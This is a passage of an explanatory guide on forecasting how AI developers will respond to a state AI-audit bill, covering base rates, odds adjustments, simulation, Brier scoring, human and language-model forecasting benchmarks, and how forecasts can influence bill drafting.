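Even that range is too narrow if the four bills resemble one another. If they share a template, Alder may have made one decision and repeated it. With an average correlation of one-third, the earlier formula for related cases gives 4 / (1 + 3 × 1/3) = 2, so the four bills provide about as much information as two independent ones. Counting them as 1.5 bills opposed out of 2 gives (1.5 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.63, and the 90% range widens to about 0.24 to 0.94.

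The uniform prior is also a choice. The University of Hawaiʻi (2025) reported that organisations supported bills in 63% of the 5,050 positions recorded in Hawaii's 2025 session and opposed them in 17%. A forecaster who used that 17% as the prior, weighted it as four bills, and counted Alder's four bills in full would get a starting probability of opposition of 0.46. But many of those organisations were probably supporting bills they had asked for. A company facing a new duty is more likely to object, so the example keeps its starting probability of 0.63.

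Short records are normal. The typical organisation in Hawaii took a position on only six bills. A forecaster can supplement a short record with the records of similar companies. *CHORUS*, which compiles interest groups' positions on bills in 17 state legislatures, offers a method that could help. It groups interest groups, and bills, by their patterns of positions, which is less arbitrary than a forecaster's own sense of which bills are comparable.

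### Step 3: adjust for this bill

The forecaster next asks how the bill differs from the four earlier ones on the drivers of a developer's stake. If all four also exposed Alder to lawsuits, the base rate already reflects Alder's dislike of liability, and adjusting for it would count it twice.

Adjustments are easiest to combine when the forecast is expressed as odds. The unrounded base rate of 0.625 is odds of 5 to 3, or 1.67. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a number above 1 for each consideration that makes opposition more likely, and by a number below 1 for each that makes it less likely.

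| What is new | Driver | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder now hires outside testers | compliance cost | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Plaintiffs could use audit reports in court | liability | 2 | 0.67 |
| Campaigners plan a stricter ballot measure if the bill fails | fallback outcome | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The three adjustments have moved the forecast only from 0.63 to 0.60. The multipliers are guesses, and tripling the odds for liability instead of doubling them would have given 0.69. Recording each one still prevents the forecaster from later claiming to have foreseen whatever happened, and it lets the author see what a concession might achieve. For example, removing the court clause lowers the forecast to 0.43.

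### Step 4: run the model on ranges

Forecasting the bill's content requires every stakeholder's position, salience and capability. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, so the table gives ranges. On the scale used earlier, 0 means no law, 25 means a duty to publish safety plans and 40 means the bill as introduced.

| Stakeholder | Position | Salience | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 40 | 80–100 | 80–100 |
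| Alder | 10–30 | 50–90 | 30–50 |
| Birch | 30–50 | 40–80 | 20–40 |
| Cedar | 0–20 | 20–60 | 20–40 |
| Trade association | 15–35 | 40–80 | 30–50 |

A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the outcome as the mean position weighted by capability and salience, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might give Alder a position of 16, a salience of 80 and a capability of 45, and produce an outcome of 30.7. If every value in a range is equally likely and the draws are independent, the outcomes average about 32, and nine in ten fall between roughly 29 and 35.

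Much of this apparent precision comes from assuming that the errors are unrelated. In a typical draw, a guess that is too low for Alder is offset by one that is too high for Cedar. But an expert who misjudges the whole industry makes the same mistake for all three developers and the association. If all four positions are at the bottom of their ranges, the central estimate falls to 27, and if they are all at the top, it rises to 37.

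The simulation also assumes that the model is correct. On the 162 EU issues described earlier, the weighted mean missed by 22.5 points on average, even though experts had supplied the inputs. A forecaster who reported "29 to 35" as the likely range for the law would therefore be badly overconfident. The simulation is better for finding out which inputs matter. Here the largest source of uncertainty is Alder's position, so an hour is better spent on Alder's past letters than on Cedar's lobbying budget.

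The forecaster should also decide what a result of 32 means before the committee votes. It might correspond to an audit every two years, for example. The forecaster should separately estimate the probability that the bill fails altogether.

### Step 5: score it against a simple rule

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than a simple rule anyone could apply, such as "every developer asks for amendments". To allow for exceptions, suppose the rule gives each developer a 0.9 probability of asking. The forecaster gives Alder 0.7, Birch 0.3 and Cedar 0.6. The staff analysis later lists Alder and Cedar under "oppose unless amended" and Birch under "support".

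| | Forecaster | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alder asked | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Birch did not | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Cedar asked | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Average Brier score | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The forecaster beats the rule only because of Birch's response. If Birch had asked for a single change, the forecaster would have averaged 0.25 and the rule 0.01. Three answers about one bill are therefore very weak evidence of skill. If a forecaster's real advantage averages 0.05 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about (2 × 0.3 / 0.05)² = 144 independent questions to distinguish it from luck.

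The rule isn't foolish, but real developers have broken it. Google and Meta took unusually strong positions against SB 1047, The Nation reported.

Scoring each step separately also helps. Alder did oppose the bill, so the base rate of 0.625 scores 0.14 on that question and the adjusted forecast of 0.60 scores 0.16. The adjustments made the forecast slightly worse. If that kept happening over many bills, the forecaster should stop making them.

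### Experts, trained forecasters and markets

Policy experts are worth asking about Alder because they know its lobbyists and history, but the probabilities they give are less reliable than their knowledge of the company. When Philip Tetlock asked professionals to predict political events up to five years ahead, they struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. There appears to be no published test of how well AI policy experts predict companies' positions on bills.

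Better evidence exists for people who practise forecasting. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events. Some were consistently better than others. Training in probability, working in a team and updating often all went with greater accuracy, as did political knowledge. (Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they need halving before anyone compares them with the scores here.)

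Combining forecasts helps as well. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, used 694,442 forecasts on 303 questions from the same series of tournaments. He gave more weight to people with good records and frequent updates, dropped the oldest forecasts and then pushed the average p away from 0.5 with the formula

p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5).

This combination beat both logistic regression and the more elaborate Bayesian networks he had expected to do better. It scored 0.985 on a measure of how well forecasts rank events that happened above events that didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If a team's average for Alder were 0.60, the formula would raise it to 0.65. The reasoning is that people who each hold only part of the evidence are too cautious, so the adjustment wouldn't be justified if the whole team had read the same two news articles.

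The most recent comparison of people with language models comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April 2026, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments) scored 80.3 out of 100 on questions from public forecasting platforms, and the best AI system scored 75.8. Always answering 0.5 would score 50. The superforecaster and AI scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059.

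Good Judgment, which published this comparison, sells superforecasters' work, but it discloses several flaws in the test. The superforecasters answered questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The superforecasters also worked under time pressure and without teams, which probably made their forecasts less accurate. Developers have released stronger models since April. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), which used questions from two quarters of a tournament on Metaculus, had already suggested that frontier models could match the average person on such a site.

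Prediction markets are reasonably accurate, and some language models rely on them. When ForecastBench included market forecasts in the prompt, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and 26 of its 122 answers were exact copies. A good score obtained this way reflects the market's accuracy rather than the model's skill. For the audit bill, a market might exist on whether it becomes law, but few people would trade on which label Alder registers. Alder's own staff might be among them, and their inside knowledge would make the price more accurate but give them an unfair advantage over other traders.

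### Language models tested on bills and lobbying

Researchers were predicting lobbying before chatbots became popular. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, trained models to tell from a US bill's text whether anyone had lobbied on it. The models were right 78% of the time, and 88% of the time for heavily lobbied bills.

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) tested whether OpenAI's models could tell if a bill in Congress was relevant to a particular company. The newer model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, and the previous model in 52.2%. Always answering "not relevant" would have been right in 70.9%. *LegalBench* (2023), a standard test of legal reasoning, later included the task.

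Knowing that a bill matters to a company isn't enough to predict what the company will do about it. Nay also had the model write a letter on behalf of Alkermes, a drug company, to the sponsor of a bill that would have made the government negotiate drug prices. The letter warmly supported the bill. It became more plausible only after Nay told the model that the company generally didn't want to be regulated.

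Later work comes closer to studying companies' actual responses. *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, 2025) describes using AI to extract interest groups' positions on bills from lobbying reports. That makes base rates easier to find, though it records past positions and doesn't predict new ones. GPS-Bench, the benchmark by Le and colleagues, tests prediction most directly. The table shows its results alongside those of Nay and of *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025).

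| Task | Language model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nay: is a bill relevant to a company? (accuracy) | 75.1% | 70.9%, always "no" |
| Kreutner and colleagues: how will a member vote? (weighted F1) | 0.79 | 0.67, always "for" |
| Le and colleagues: will a measure pass? (balanced accuracy) | 0.80, or 0.89 with a list of earlier events | 0.86, from the jurisdiction alone |
| Le and colleagues: which of 15 actions will a stakeholder take? (F1) | 0.25 | 0.12, always "comply" |

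Balanced accuracy is the average of a forecaster's accuracy on measures that passed and on measures that failed, so guessing scores 0.5. A model that read a summary of each measure did worse than someone who knew only where the measure came from. Two newer models scored 0.51 and 0.55 when given only the jurisdiction and titles of US bills.

The last row matters most for forecasting resistance. The 15 actions include lobbying, opposing, supporting and suing, and the test covered 2,466 pairs of a stakeholder and a measure. In about half of them, researchers had confirmed that the stakeholder took no public action. The model with the best score, Qwen2.5-72B, identified only 1% of these cases when given the stakeholders' past actions. DeepSeek-V3 identified 60% but was worse at predicting what stakeholders did in the other cases. Models that predict action from every stakeholder would be a poor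 guide to disputes like the one over New York's RAISE Act, which Google and Meta let trade groups oppose for them.

Le and colleagues also tested the simpler question of whether a company would support, comply with or oppose a measure. The F1 score of 0.69 is more encouraging, but the paper gives no simple rule to compare it with.

All these scores may be too high because a model's training data may include the outcomes. Le and colleagues' main model was supposed to have no training data from after September 2021, yet it correctly gave four of six facts about outcomes from 2023 or later. Researchers can instruct a model to ignore later information, as *Large Language Models* (2024) did in one of two prompts about 10,000 congressional bills, but the instruction doesn't remove that information from the model. The safest test is to predict the outcomes of bills that are still pending. Le and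 colleagues have stored 68 such predictions and plan to score them after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Simulating the stakeholders

A forecaster can tell a language model to play Alder and see what it does, instead of asking it for a probability. This works fairly well for some individuals. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) describes agents based on long interviews with more than 1,000 people. The agents reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, as Kreutner and colleagues explain. Nobody can interview a company in the same way, since its executives, lawyers and researchers would give different answers.

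Legislators are a closer comparison. Kreutner and colleagues had models play 710 members of the European Parliament in 47 votes held in 2024. The models received each member's party and background, as well as speeches from the debate before the vote, which a forecaster working months ahead wouldn't have. The best model predicted the majority position of a political group 86% of the time. It predicted too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions, and it was least accurate for groups at the political extremes. The most useful information was each member's national party, which has no real equivalent for companies.

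A simulation can look plausible without being accurate. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies that used simulated agents, 15 of which judged their results only by whether they looked plausible. Le and colleagues checked their own results against public records and found little benefit from having the agents talk to each other. When ten agents debated US limits on chip exports, they exchanged 270 messages and none changed its position. In a broader test of predicting whether a measure would help or harm each stakeholder, a single model that was given all the stakeholders at once scored 0.77. Separate agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of discussion.

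The simulated alliances need particular care. In one run, the agents for Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed working with the other on SB 1047, although the real companies disagreed about the bill. In another case, the agents for Nvidia and Microsoft each chose the other as a partner in a federal research programme, to which the real companies contributed separately.

A record of past behaviour helped. A longer description of a stakeholder's interests lowered one model's score from 0.61 to 0.45, while adding examples of how similar stakeholders had fared under earlier measures raised it to 0.72. For Alder, four old position letters are probably more useful than a page about its values.

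*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people care less about losses than real people do, and more about immediate rewards. If simulated companies share these biases, they will underreact to a liability clause, because its cost is a possible large loss years away.

For the audit bill, experts should supply facts and ranges, and a small team of trained forecasters should set the probabilities. A language model can search for past positions and suggest stakeholders the team has missed. The team should use the model's own probabilities only after they have proved more accurate than the base rate on bills the model couldn't have seen.

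### When a forecast changes the bill

The author of the audit bill may read the forecast and act on it. Suppose she values the full bill at 100 and thinks it has a 40% chance of passing if Alder opposes it and 70% if Alder doesn't. A weaker version, with an audit every two years, is worth 70 to her and has an 80% chance either way. If Alder opposes the full bill with probability q, the two versions are worth

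full bill: 100 × (0.7 − 0.3q)

weaker bill: 70 × 0.8 = 56.

At the forecast of 0.60, the full bill is worth 52, less than the weakened bill, so she weakens it. The two bills are worth the same when q is about 0.47. If Alder's true probability of opposing was 0.30, the full bill was worth 61, and the forecast led her to give up an annual audit.

Alder gains from a forecast that overstates its opposition. If it knows the author is listening, it can issue warnings until her estimate passes 0.47 and never have to spend anything on a campaign. Drafters do listen to industry. In 2024, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told KQED that California lawmakers were open to its input on their AI bills. In open letters that year, critics warned that SB 1047 "could inadvertently threaten the vibrancy of California's technology economy". They may have believed this, but they would have had reason to write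 it even if they didn't.

Since Alder could easily make such statements without meaning them, the forecaster should rely more on what it has done, such as its votes within the trade association or its spending on earlier bills. Past actions can also mislead, because a company that expects to face many bills might oppose a harmless one just to build a reputation for opposing regulation.

Once the author changes the bill, nobody can find out whether Alder would have opposed the original. If Alder accepts the weaker version, the forecast of opposition looks wrong, though it may have been right about the original. The forecaster can make the question conditional on the yearly audit staying in the bill, and cancel it otherwise. But then the remaining questions come mostly from bills whose authors expected little opposition, so the forecaster can't use them to judge how accurate forecasts are for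 the most disputed bills.

There is still a good case for using forecasts in drafting. Legislators already guess how companies will react, often after talking to the companies' lobbyists, and a written forecast with a track record is easier to challenge than a guess. A forecast can also help save a bill with a small change. In the example, removing the court clause lowers the probability of Alder's opposition from 0.60 to 0.43, just low enough for the author to keep yearly audits. If the court clause does little for safety, removing it is better than halving the number of audits.

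The objection is that forecasts give opponents influence before they have done anything. If an author removes a clause because she expects a fight, its supporters never get to defend it, and there may be no record of the removal. A company's request for an amendment, by contrast, usually leaves a letter, a hearing or at least a lobbying report. Forecasts could also favour the companies that have fought hardest in the past, whether or not their objections were good.

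A drafter who expected an audit requirement to fail in Illinois, as it had in California, might have left it out of SB 315, and the state would have lost a provision that turned out to have wide support.

The objection is strongest when a forecast decides how much safety a bill should demand, and weaker when it only helps choose between two ways of achieving the same thing. A bill's author could limit the damage by introducing the version she wants, using forecasts only to prepare amendments, and publishing the forecast with any amendment it prompts. Publication would let supporters dispute the numbers and hold the forecaster accountable for them.
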